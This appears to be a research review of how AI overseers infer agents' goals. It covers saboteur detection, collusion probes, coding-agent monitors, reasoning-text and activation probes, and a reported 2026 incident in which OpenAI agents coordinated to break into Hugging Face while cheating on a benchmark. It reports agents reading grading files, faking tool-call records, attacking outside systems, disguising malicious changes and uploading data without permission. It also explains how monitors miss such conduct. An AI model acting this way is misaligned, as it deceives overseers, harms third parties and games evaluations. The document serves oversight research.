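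| One | GPT-4.1-mini, tuned | Hit rate 100%, false alarm rate 17.8% |

"Tuned" means that the researchers trained the model further on 50 labelled examples.

The ten-round test had only 50 records, of which o3 judged 41 correctly. The paper gives a 95% interval of 80.4% to 83.6%, which is too narrow to reflect how much the result might change with other teams. The usual interval for 41 out of 50 is about 69% to 90%, so the small difference between o3 and GPT-4.1 doesn't show which is the better overseer.

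Musaffar and colleagues attribute the untuned models' verdicts on single rounds to a "benign bias", which they compare to the tendency of language models to flatter their users. But one round may just be too little evidence. The assistant gave a wrong answer in 25% of rounds when it was helpful and in 69% when it was malicious, so one wrong answer favours malice by less than 3 to 1. If one assistant in ten were malicious, a wrong answer would raise the probability only to about 24%, and "harmless" would still be the better verdict. Seven wrong answers in ten rounds are much stronger evidence:

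(0.69 / 0.25)⁷ × (0.31 / 0.75)³ ≈ 86 to 1.

In this dataset, about 80% of the wrong answers were in fact lies, but the untuned models had no way of knowing that.

### What the models could have relied on

The calculation above assumes that the overseer knows which answers were wrong, but the paper contradicts itself about this. It says that the models did not receive the correct answers, yet its description of the records and the instructions to the models that it reprints both include them.

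If the models saw the correct answers, they could have solved much of the task by counting wrong answers. An overseer that calls the assistant malicious whenever at least five of its ten answers are wrong would be right about 93% of the time, assuming that rounds are independent and lies are equally common in all the later rounds. This is better than any of the models. The paper states that simple heuristics do not easily identify the sabotage, but it reports no score for such a rule.

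On single rounds, the tuned model performs much like a rule that flags every wrong answer. Such a rule would catch all 260 lies, but it would also flag the assistant's honest mistakes, which make up about 63 of the 365 rounds without a lie (17%). The tuned model caught all the lies in its test and had a false alarm rate of 17.8%. It may have learned to recognise wrong answers without learning anything about why the assistant gave them.

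Cherep and colleagues cite the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's principle that animal behaviour should not be attributed to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. When the assistant gives a wrong answer, the simpler explanation is that it did not know the right one.

The records contain a clue that could distinguish sabotage from ignorance. When all three students were right, the malicious assistant always gave the right answer too, whereas an assistant that was just bad at trivia would sometimes get those questions wrong. In some versions of the instructions, the researchers told the models about the malicious assistant's strategy. But the experiment can't show whether a model can tell malice from incompetence, because the helpful assistant was right 75% of the time and no team played with an honest assistant that was wrong as often as the malicious one.

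Even without the correct answers, the models could have relied on the students' opinions. The students learned the correct answer after every round, and the models could read their chat. The paper describes the signal as strictly non-verbal, but that is true only of the assistant, which sent no messages. In *Learning to Lie*, language models that had to divide the influence points themselves did better with the chat than with only the record of who had been right. An overseer that reads the chat may therefore be repeating the judgment of three people who already know that the assistant has let them down. The points could also reveal the students' distrust, but when the researchers removed the points and the question difficulty from the records, only o3 did worse, and the other three models improved.

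Timing is another possible cue. In the ten-round and five-round tests, every harmless record comes from rounds 1 to 10 and every malicious one from rounds 11 to 25. In the single-round data, all the lies also come from the later rounds, but so do 115 of the 365 rounds without a lie. By the later rounds, the students know each other better and may be tired or write less, whatever the assistant does. An untuned model has no obvious reason to link these changes to malice, but a tuned model can learn the link from its 50 examples. In the five-round test, the tuned model could also have trained on other records from the teams it was tested on. A few teams whose assistant stayed helpful for all 25 rounds would have shown how much timing contributed, but there were none.

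### How many alarms are enough

A model that judges one round at a time could warn a team during the game. Musaffar and colleagues flag an assistant only when its number of alarms exceeds a threshold, so that honest mistakes don't set off a warning. Accuracy was highest, at about 78%, with a threshold of three.

A fixed threshold stops working as the record gets longer, because a harmless agent keeps collecting false alarms. Suppose the overseer flags an agent at its third alarm. If the false alarm rate per round is f and rounds are independent, the share of harmless agents flagged within T rounds is

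1 − [(1 − f)ᵀ + T f (1 − f)ᵀ⁻¹ + ½ T(T − 1) f² (1 − f)ᵀ⁻²].

The three terms in brackets are the probabilities of no false alarms, exactly one and exactly two. With f = 17.8%, the results are as follows:

| Rounds | Average number of false alarms | Harmless agents flagged at the third alarm | Alarms to require if at most 5% of harmless agents may be flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 26% | 5 |
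| 25 | 4.5 | 85% | 9 |
| 100 | 17.8 | Almost all | 25 |
| 1,000 | 178 | Almost all | 199 |

If "exceeds three" means that the overseer flags an agent only after a fourth alarm, it still flags 9% of harmless agents within 10 rounds and 67% within 25.

The threshold has to rise with the number of rounds because the average number of false alarms does. It can rise a little more slowly, since chance variation grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The share of rounds that must have an alarm therefore falls from 50% in the top row to about 20% in the bottom row, which makes long records useful for catching an agent that rarely misbehaves. An agent that sets off an alarm in 30% of its rounds would usually go undetected over 10 rounds, but over 1,000 it would set off about 300 alarms, far above the threshold of 199.

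However, an alarm count kept over many rounds is slow to reflect a change in behaviour. Suppose an agent sets off 178 alarms in 1,000 harmless rounds, then starts setting one off in every round. The count takes about 26 more rounds to reach the rising threshold, but the sabotage in the trivia game lasted only 15 rounds.

The overseer could instead count alarms only over the last ten rounds, but then a harmless agent has many more chances to be flagged by accident. A threshold of five alarms flags about 2% of harmless agents in any one ten-round window, but 87% of them at least once over 100 separate windows. Either way, the overseer needs a limit on false accusations over an agent's whole period of work.

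Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. For example, an honest assistant that knows little about sport may set off several false alarms in a row when the team keeps getting sports questions. The overseer would therefore flag some harmless agents much sooner than the table suggests and others much later.

### Committees with secret members

In the trivia game, the overseer judged a single agent. Mohsin and Rahman tested overseers on whole groups in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026). In their simulations, committees of three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options, one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 of the runs, one or more members had secret instructions to steer the committee towards the other option. When there were several, they could also exchange private messages.

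Two language models read only the public discussion and estimated how likely each agent was to be secretly coordinating. The researchers evaluated them by AUROC, the probability that an overseer gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run with collusion than to a randomly chosen run without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect overseer has an AUROC of 1.

Both models reached 0.97 when they read the record after the vote, but a rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the unsupported option reached 0.99. Before the vote, both models scored 0.67. With thresholds that allowed false alarms in 1% of harmless runs, one caught 10% of the attempts and the other 25%. An overseer usually wants to know about collusion before the decision, and scores from records that include the vote don't show how poorly a model does at that point.

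Part of the problem is that there was often little public evidence of collusion. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the secret target in public before the vote. A colluder who has kept quiet so far has the same public record as an honest member with nothing to add.

Mohsin and Rahman also included a control that the trivia game lacked. Some agents received the same secret instructions as the colluders, along with a note that they had decided to refuse. A simple classifier used only the length and number of an agent's messages, its place in the speaking order and the size of the committee, not what the agent said. It separated colluders from agents without special instructions quite well (AUROC 0.88) but barely separated them from those who refused (0.54). A test that compares colluders only with ordinary agents can therefore make a monitor look good when it only detects that they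 write differently.

The overseers were Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Small-24B, both small open-weight models, and Qwen3-14B also played all the agents. Larger current models may well notice more in the discussions, but they would still face agents that are careful about what they say in public. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) found that language-model agents can recognise potential partners through hints in an ordinary public discussion, and that monitors able to read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges.

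### Decisions a coding agent did not mention

There are tests of newer models on the records of coding agents. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, on a benchmark called AgentMonBench. It consists of three sets of 100 examples:

- **Omitted requirements.** The researchers deleted conditions from a document that specifies what a program should do. The overseer has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened document no longer covers.
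- **Silent changes.** The document is complete, but the code departs from it in five places without failing the existing tests. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers might also accept answers with a similar meaning.
- **Real sessions.** The overseer reads a record of a real user working with a coding agent, up to the point where the user objects to something. It has to work out which of the agent's decisions the user should have been asked to check.

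These records can be very long, and the relevant evidence is often scattered, so Sun and colleagues built an *evidence-grounded behaviour graph*. A program that doesn't use a language model cuts the record into numbered pieces and groups those that belong to the same activity. In a session, a group contains the user's request, the agent's actions and its reply. The program then links related groups. The overseer reads the graph instead of the raw record and can trace every item back to its source.

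With raw session records, the eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the right decision, as judged by two other language models. The graph improved the scores of seven models, but the best score was only 0.52. The three models compared by session length did worse on long records. On average, they cited at least one relevant piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

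Every example in the main test contained something to find. In a further test, the researchers added examples with nothing the user needed to know and asked the same three models whether to alert the user. Each cell gives the hit rate, then the false alarm rate.

| Overseer | What it read | Omitted requirements | Silent changes | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw record | 64%, 28% | 84%, 52% | 90%, 88% |
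| GPT-5.6 Luna | Graph | 76%, 22% | 86%, 58% | 94%, 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Raw record | 76%, 22% | 86%, 38% | 50%, 40% |
| Kimi K3 | Graph | 84%, 20% | 88%, 22% | 58%, 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw record | 70%, 24% | 72%, 24% | 46%, 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Graph | 80%, 16% | 76%, 12% | 54%, 16% |

Each rate is based on 50 examples, so one example changes it by two percentage points. But the graph raised the hit rate in all nine comparisons and lowered the false alarm rate in eight.

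On real sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna alerted the user almost every time, whether or not there was a reason to. The untuned models in the trivia game made the opposite mistake and called every round harmless. Language models evidently have no uniform tendency to trust other agents, so anyone using one as an overseer would have to measure its bias on the kind of records it will read. If one session in 20 contained a decision worth raising, about 15% of GLM-5.3's alerts with the graph would be correct, compared with less than 6% of Luna's. An alert from Luna would therefore barely change the probability that a session contained such a decision.

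None of these scores measure whether a model can infer an agent's goal. The researchers planted the silent changes themselves with the help of AI, so no agent chose them for a reason. The omitted requirements are gaps in a document, and the code may do exactly what the original document specified. Only the real sessions contain decisions by an agent, and their ground truth is what the user objected to. In one example, an agent's cleanup step risks deleting saved data that the user wants to keep. An overseer gets credit for pointing this out whether the agent misunderstood the request, forgot it or ignored it.

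### Records that the agent does not write

An overseer that relies on a coding agent's own log may also miss what happened, because the log lists the commands the agent ran but not everything those commands did. For example, if an agent runs a script that is supposed to refresh a cache but also uploads the user's private keys, the log will show only one command that finished without an error.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore records an agent from the outside. It runs the agent on an isolated virtual machine and logs the network traffic and system calls of the agent and every program it starts. System calls are requests that programs make to the operating system, for instance to open a file or contact a server. Fixed rules then check the log for forbidden actions, such as reading a private key or connecting to a server that is not on the task's list.

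To test the rules, the researchers gave a coding agent based on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max tasks that came with instruction files. In 25 runs, the files directed the agent to a malicious script, and it carried out the attack in 18 of them. AgentSpy detected 14 of the 18 attacks and raised no alert in the other seven runs or in 25 control runs without the malicious instruction. With only 32 harmless runs, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 9%.

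In all four missed attacks, the script added an attacker's address to the settings of a code project, which would do harm only if the agent later sent code to that address. The rules check one system call at a time, so they miss an action that is dangerous only in combination with a later one.

An AgentSpy alert shows that something forbidden happened, but not that the agent was pursuing a harmful goal. The agents in this test were following instructions that came with their task. Bühler and colleagues also describe two real cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, an agent had already found the right data but uploaded it to a public website without permission because it needed a web address that its browser tool could cite. In the other, several agents were building a spreadsheet together and were supposed to use only local files. A fault prevented them from reading each other's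 files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-sharing service. In both cases, the network traffic would show data leaving for an outside server, just as it would in a theft.

AgentSpy also summarises which commands an agent ran, which files it used, which servers it contacted, and how often it did each. The researchers collected these summaries for 77 tasks, with three models doing each task three times. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more similar to each other than runs in a set that included another task. The test was fairly easy because the other task was always the one whose instruction files differed most.

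The summaries revealed more about how agents had passed their tests. All three runs passed in 88 combinations of task and model. Two of the researchers read the summaries for these and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 combinations. In six, an agent had read the files used to grade its work. In 15 combinations, which could overlap with the 16, at least one run reached the result without using the guidance supplied for the task. In two of these 15, the agent had run the benchmark's own solution instead of working out the answer.

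These findings are cases where an agent departed from what the developers wanted, but the summaries don't explain why. An agent that opens the grading files may be trying to cheat, or it may have found them while exploring. The two researchers had a list of the commands, files and servers in every run, but when an agent's intent was unclear, they read its log, which also contains its reasoning.

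## What reasoning text and internal activations add to actions

Reasoning text can help most when several goals would have produced the same actions, as in the runs where AgentSpy's summaries left an agent's intent unclear.

Suppose B follows A around every corner, which fits a chase and an escort equally well, and that 10% of such pairs are chases and 90% are escorts. Now suppose the overseer can also read what B writes before it moves. If 60% of chasers mention wanting to catch A and 1% of escorts write something similar, then after such a remark the probability of a chase is

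(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 87%.

If B writes nothing of the kind, the probability falls from 10% to about 4%. Both figures depend on how openly chasers write about their goal.

| Share of chasers that mention catching A | Probability of a chase if B mentions it | Probability of a chase if B does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87% | 4% |
| 20% | 69% | 8% |
| 5% | 36% | 9.6% |

With chasers as guarded as those in the bottom row, an overseer who finds nothing suspicious in B's reasoning has learned almost nothing.

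An ideal overseer can't do worse by reading an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, because it could always ignore the text, but a real overseer can misread the text or believe it too readily. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) derives the gap between a monitor of actions and the best possible reader of reasoning. It also argues that practical reasoning monitors can outperform practical monitors of outputs.

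### Monitors with and without the reasoning

Some misconduct is obvious from an agent's commands alone. In *A False Average* (2026), a monitor given only the actions of three AI agents flagged 126 of the 127 cases in which they had cheated by taking a shortcut, so adding their reasoning text could hardly have improved the hit rate.

Reasoning text adds more when an agent's plans don't show in its tool calls. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without access to reasoning on records from ControlArena, a collection of tests in which an agent may pursue a hidden side task alongside its assigned one. Access to the reasoning improved detection when an agent wrote openly about the side task but its tool calls contained no sign of it. Such an agent may have carried out the side task in a way that looked like ordinary work, or it may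 have planned the task but never attempted it. An overseer trying to stop harm would treat these two cases differently, but in both the reasoning is evidence about the agent's goal.

The largest measured gaps between reasoning and answers come from tests with short answers. Researchers add a misleading hint to a question and check whether the model admits that the hint influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a monitor that reads only the final answer misses 55.4% of the cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. For Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, it misses more than 90%, although cut-off answers account for a modest part of Step-3.5-Flash's figure. The opposite case, in which only the answer mentions the hint, is rare (0.5%).

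An answer can stop showing what influenced it simply by getting shorter. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their computation through the same layers several times. Monitors that read only "actions", which in these tasks meant the final answer, did much worse than monitors that read the reasoning or everything. On some tasks the gap widened when the model used more passes. In several examples from one small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the answer got shorter and no longer explained how a cue in the prompt had led to it, even though the instructions asked for a brief explanation. The preceding reasoning still stated the connection. The paper presents these as selected illustrations, not as evidence that the model was hiding anything.

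These results probably exaggerate what an overseer of software agents would gain. A final answer of a few lines contains far less evidence than a record of several hundred tool calls. The cheats in *A False Average* were easy to catch because the commands themselves showed what the agents were doing.

### Reasons that the text leaves out

Reasoning text may not reflect what drives an agent. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of cases where it had influenced the model. Someone reading both would have concluded that the model had worked out the answer by itself.

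*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) replies that a monitor doesn't need a complete account of the model's thinking. It distinguishes *faithfulness*, whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, from *monitorability*, whether a monitor can use the text to detect dangerous actions. The text is monitorable if, whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part appears in readable form. An agent planning a long deception would have to work out the steps somewhere, and if it can do so only in writing, the overseer can read them.

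This argument is good for difficult actions but weak for easy ones. Following a hint takes no planning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. The argument also fails if a model reasons in an encoded or illegible way, or does the necessary reasoning without writing it out. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* names these as the two main ways monitorability can fail. More capable models can presumably do more without writing it out, so more actions may count as easy.

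Even monitorable reasoning text may not identify an agent's goal. If B writes "I need to reach A before it gets to the lift", this helps an overseer predict what B will do next, but either a chaser or an escort could have written it.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* found a benefit from including reasoning text, but restricts its main tests to actions because the text may be unavailable or unfaithful. It recommends adding the text where it is trustworthy. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* suggests flagging any case in which the reasoning and the answer differ in content. For an agent, the equivalent would be to compare its stated plan with its next tool calls. That would catch an agent whose actions differ from its stated plan, but not one whose real reason appears in neither.

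### Reading the activations

An overseer with access to the model's internal activations can look for reasons that the text omits. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which activation patterns go with a particular behaviour.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) applies probes to recruited agents that may give in and leak a secret. One comparison covered 1,995 calls to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes reasoning before it replies. The probe read the activations on the reasoning, while two language models, Jev and GPT-5-nano, read the reasoning as text. The researchers scored all three by AUROC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

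| Detector | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.93 | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Jev, reading the text | 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.65 |
| GPT-5-nano, reading the text | 0.36 | 0.30 to 0.42 |

GPT-5-nano did worse than guessing, which means that it usually found the leaking calls less suspicious than the others.

The researchers compared calls only with others from the same scenario and round, so the probe could not score well by recognising the topic or the stage of the conversation. A trained monitor might have done so in the trivia game.

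The text monitors were at a disadvantage in two ways. First, if the agent wrote out the secret in its reasoning, the researchers replaced everything from that point on with a placeholder so that the monitors couldn't simply spot it, which also removed whatever the agent wrote next. Second, unlike the text monitors, the probe was trained on labelled calls. Such training made a large difference in the trivia game, so it may account for part of the gap between 0.93 and 0.60.

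The probe predicts that an agent is about to leak a secret, but it doesn't identify the motive. The agent might want to help its recruiter, believe the recruiter is entitled to know, or have lost track of its instructions. If the probe scores all three cases alike, the overseer can block the leak in time but still doesn't know which agents would try again. Training a probe to distinguish the motives would require labelled examples of each, so the overseer would already need another way to tell them apart.

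### A break-in with three explanations

A large practical test of the contrast between kinds of evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the *flag*, as proof. Its creators estimate that about 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

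OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. They left more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

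Hugging Face had to infer the motive for the intrusion from actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes running language-model agents over a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a fuller account from the company, based on about 17,600 reconstructed actions. In that account, the company concluded that, "as far as we were able to infer", the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions. OpenAI initially described the target more broadly, as secret information that the models could use to cheat.

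METR agreed that the agents wanted to cheat, but thought the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would grade them. The actions fit either explanation, because an agent would search private datasets for earlier attempts at its task whether it was looking for solutions or trying to understand the scorer. A record of an earlier attempt might also reveal how the scorer had judged it.

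### What the agents already had

The messages help separate the two motives. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any of their tasks. The attack began in earnest more than two days later, so by then the agents didn't need to steal flags from anyone.

They nevertheless held back from using them because they believed, from reading the paper on ExploitGym, that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified weakness. They therefore looked for a general way to make a cheat look legitimate, which required information about the scorer that they didn't have. Most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the attack was part of this search.

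As METR understands it, their belief was false. OpenAI had set up no such check, and an agent only had to submit the flag it had calculated to pass. An overseer who knew the real scoring rules, and assumed that the agents did too, would have seen no reason for them to attack anyone to pass the test. An inverse planning model given the correct rules would probably have assigned a higher probability to some other goal, such as stealing data for its own sake. The agents had an ordinary goal and a mistaken belief, and according to Bellot and colleagues' theorems, this combination can lead to wrong predictions.

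Messages are actions, so an overseer with the complete trace could have learned this much without reading any reasoning. Hugging Face had difficulty partly because it saw only some of the actions. But the agents wrote their messages in a dense private shorthand, and METR found them hard to understand without the surrounding transcripts.

### The reasons agents gave

METR relied mainly on reasoning text to infer the motive. It had language-model agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and label every reason those 100 agents gave.

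| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts, from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

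At least 86 of the 100 must have given both of the first two reasons, since 97 and 89 add up to 186, so the labels do not separate agents that wanted solutions from agents that wanted the scorer. METR's analysis also assigned each agent one main motive. For about 60%, it was to understand the scorer or get its code, and for about 30%, it was to get solutions or records of other attempts. METR thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that many agents in the smaller group may have wanted the records for something other than a solution.

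Hugging Face's explanation may therefore be right about a substantial minority of the agents. It was also a reasonable inference from what the company could see, since stealing answers is the more familiar way to cheat on a test.

Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. One of its main coordinators reasoned that other agents' logs might contain something new even if every attempt in them had failed. Some of these agents seem to have joined in the hope of finding something useful, so we can't assume that every agent had settled on a particular goal.

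Actions were better evidence of who took part and when. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it, but this figure does not show why. They might each have wanted the same information, followed an assignment or copied the others. One agent combined several of these motives in its reasoning, noting that the attack was outside its assignment but that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

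The attack's decline is just as ambiguous. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, which is consistent with the agents having found what they wanted or given up. But a large share of the agents on the board, including the attack's main coordinators, had stopped running at about 01:30 that morning, probably because an outside process ended their runs. METR attributes the fall partly to these stopped runs and partly to the lack of useful findings about the scorer.

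### Sacrifices on the message board

On the board, agents often volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances, which looks like strong evidence of cooperation. Some tried to take down their own target program to see what would replace it, knowing that they would almost certainly fail their task if nothing did. From its actions alone, such an agent would seem to have made a fatal mistake.

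The messages show that other agents had asked for these experiments. One agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another pressed a hesitant volunteer to honour its commitment, arguing that the volunteer had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others.

The argument that volunteers had nothing to lose came from what agents on the board believed about the scorer. Agents that had seen their flag in a forbidden way called themselves "poisoned" and expected to fail whatever they did. One with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment, then decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought it was giving up very little, but it could have passed by submitting the flag. An overseer who calculated the sacrifice from the real scoring rules would have overestimated the agent's generosity.

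Other cases are harder to explain by self-interest. Several agents left scripts that would report on the scorer only after their own runs had ended, when they could no longer use the information. One wrote that it would not see the result and that setting up the script was "altruistic". Another agent had proposed the idea and prepared its own script, but removed it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task too high. Its recorded actions would show only that it wrote a script and deleted it.

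Even when an agent writes that it wants to help, the text doesn't show where that wish came from. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations. The agents may also have taken messages on the board as instructions. Under either explanation, they would behave differently than if they had a general concern for other agents, for example towards agents that never sent requests. METR did not investigate how the behaviour had developed in training.

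Reasoning and messages also revealed restraint, which leaves little or no trace in the actions. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea, so there was no email for Hugging Face's log to record. But such restraint was rare. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and METR found that ethical doubts seldom limited what they did.

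### Altered records of actions

In this incident, the record of actions was in one respect less reliable than the reasoning, although overseers often prefer actions because an agent can write anything but has to act to get results. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that an agent had faked, so the transcript showed a command or output that differed from what had really happened.

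The agents developed these fakes because they expected the scorer to read their actions. METR found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. The fakes METR found were small tests that were easy to spot, but it could not rule out having missed better ones.

The agents showed no comparable interest in altering their reasoning. METR searched for attempts to manipulate it and found none, but doesn't know why. It suggests that training may have made the agents unconcerned about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on that text. If so, the reasoning was informative partly because the agents did not expect it to count against them. Agents that expected a grader to read their reasoning might treat it the way these agents treated their actions.

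Some actions revealed more about deception of humans than the reasoning did. In its searches, METR found that agents often wrote about getting past automated security checks but very rarely about evading people. Yet some agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes they made to Hugging Face's systems. Those descriptions are evidence of deception whether or not the agents wrote down a plan to deceive.

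### How firm METR's conclusion is

To check how complete its transcripts were, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for their senders in the transcripts. It found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases and a likely sender in six more. It estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR had based its second draft on an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

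The analysis of motives is less reliable. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had no time to check the agents' classification of motives in detail. Elsewhere in the investigation, these agents overlooked a large amount of data for a chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators, though it found no specific instance of this. Sol did tend to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and it seems to have accepted some of the excuses in the agents' reasoning. When one agent submitted a malicious change under an innocent description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.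 A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, thought the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is not an independent check on METR's conclusion, because METR's work informed OpenAI's analysis.

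The evidence for the scorer motive also consists of what agents wrote and did during a single incident. Nobody has tested how they would have acted if they had known how the scorer worked. A stronger test would be to run the same agents again, give some of them the scorer's code at the start, and see whether those agents still went after Hugging Face. If they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, most should lose interest, but if they were looking for solutions, they should carry on. METR could not run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, even for its own researchers.
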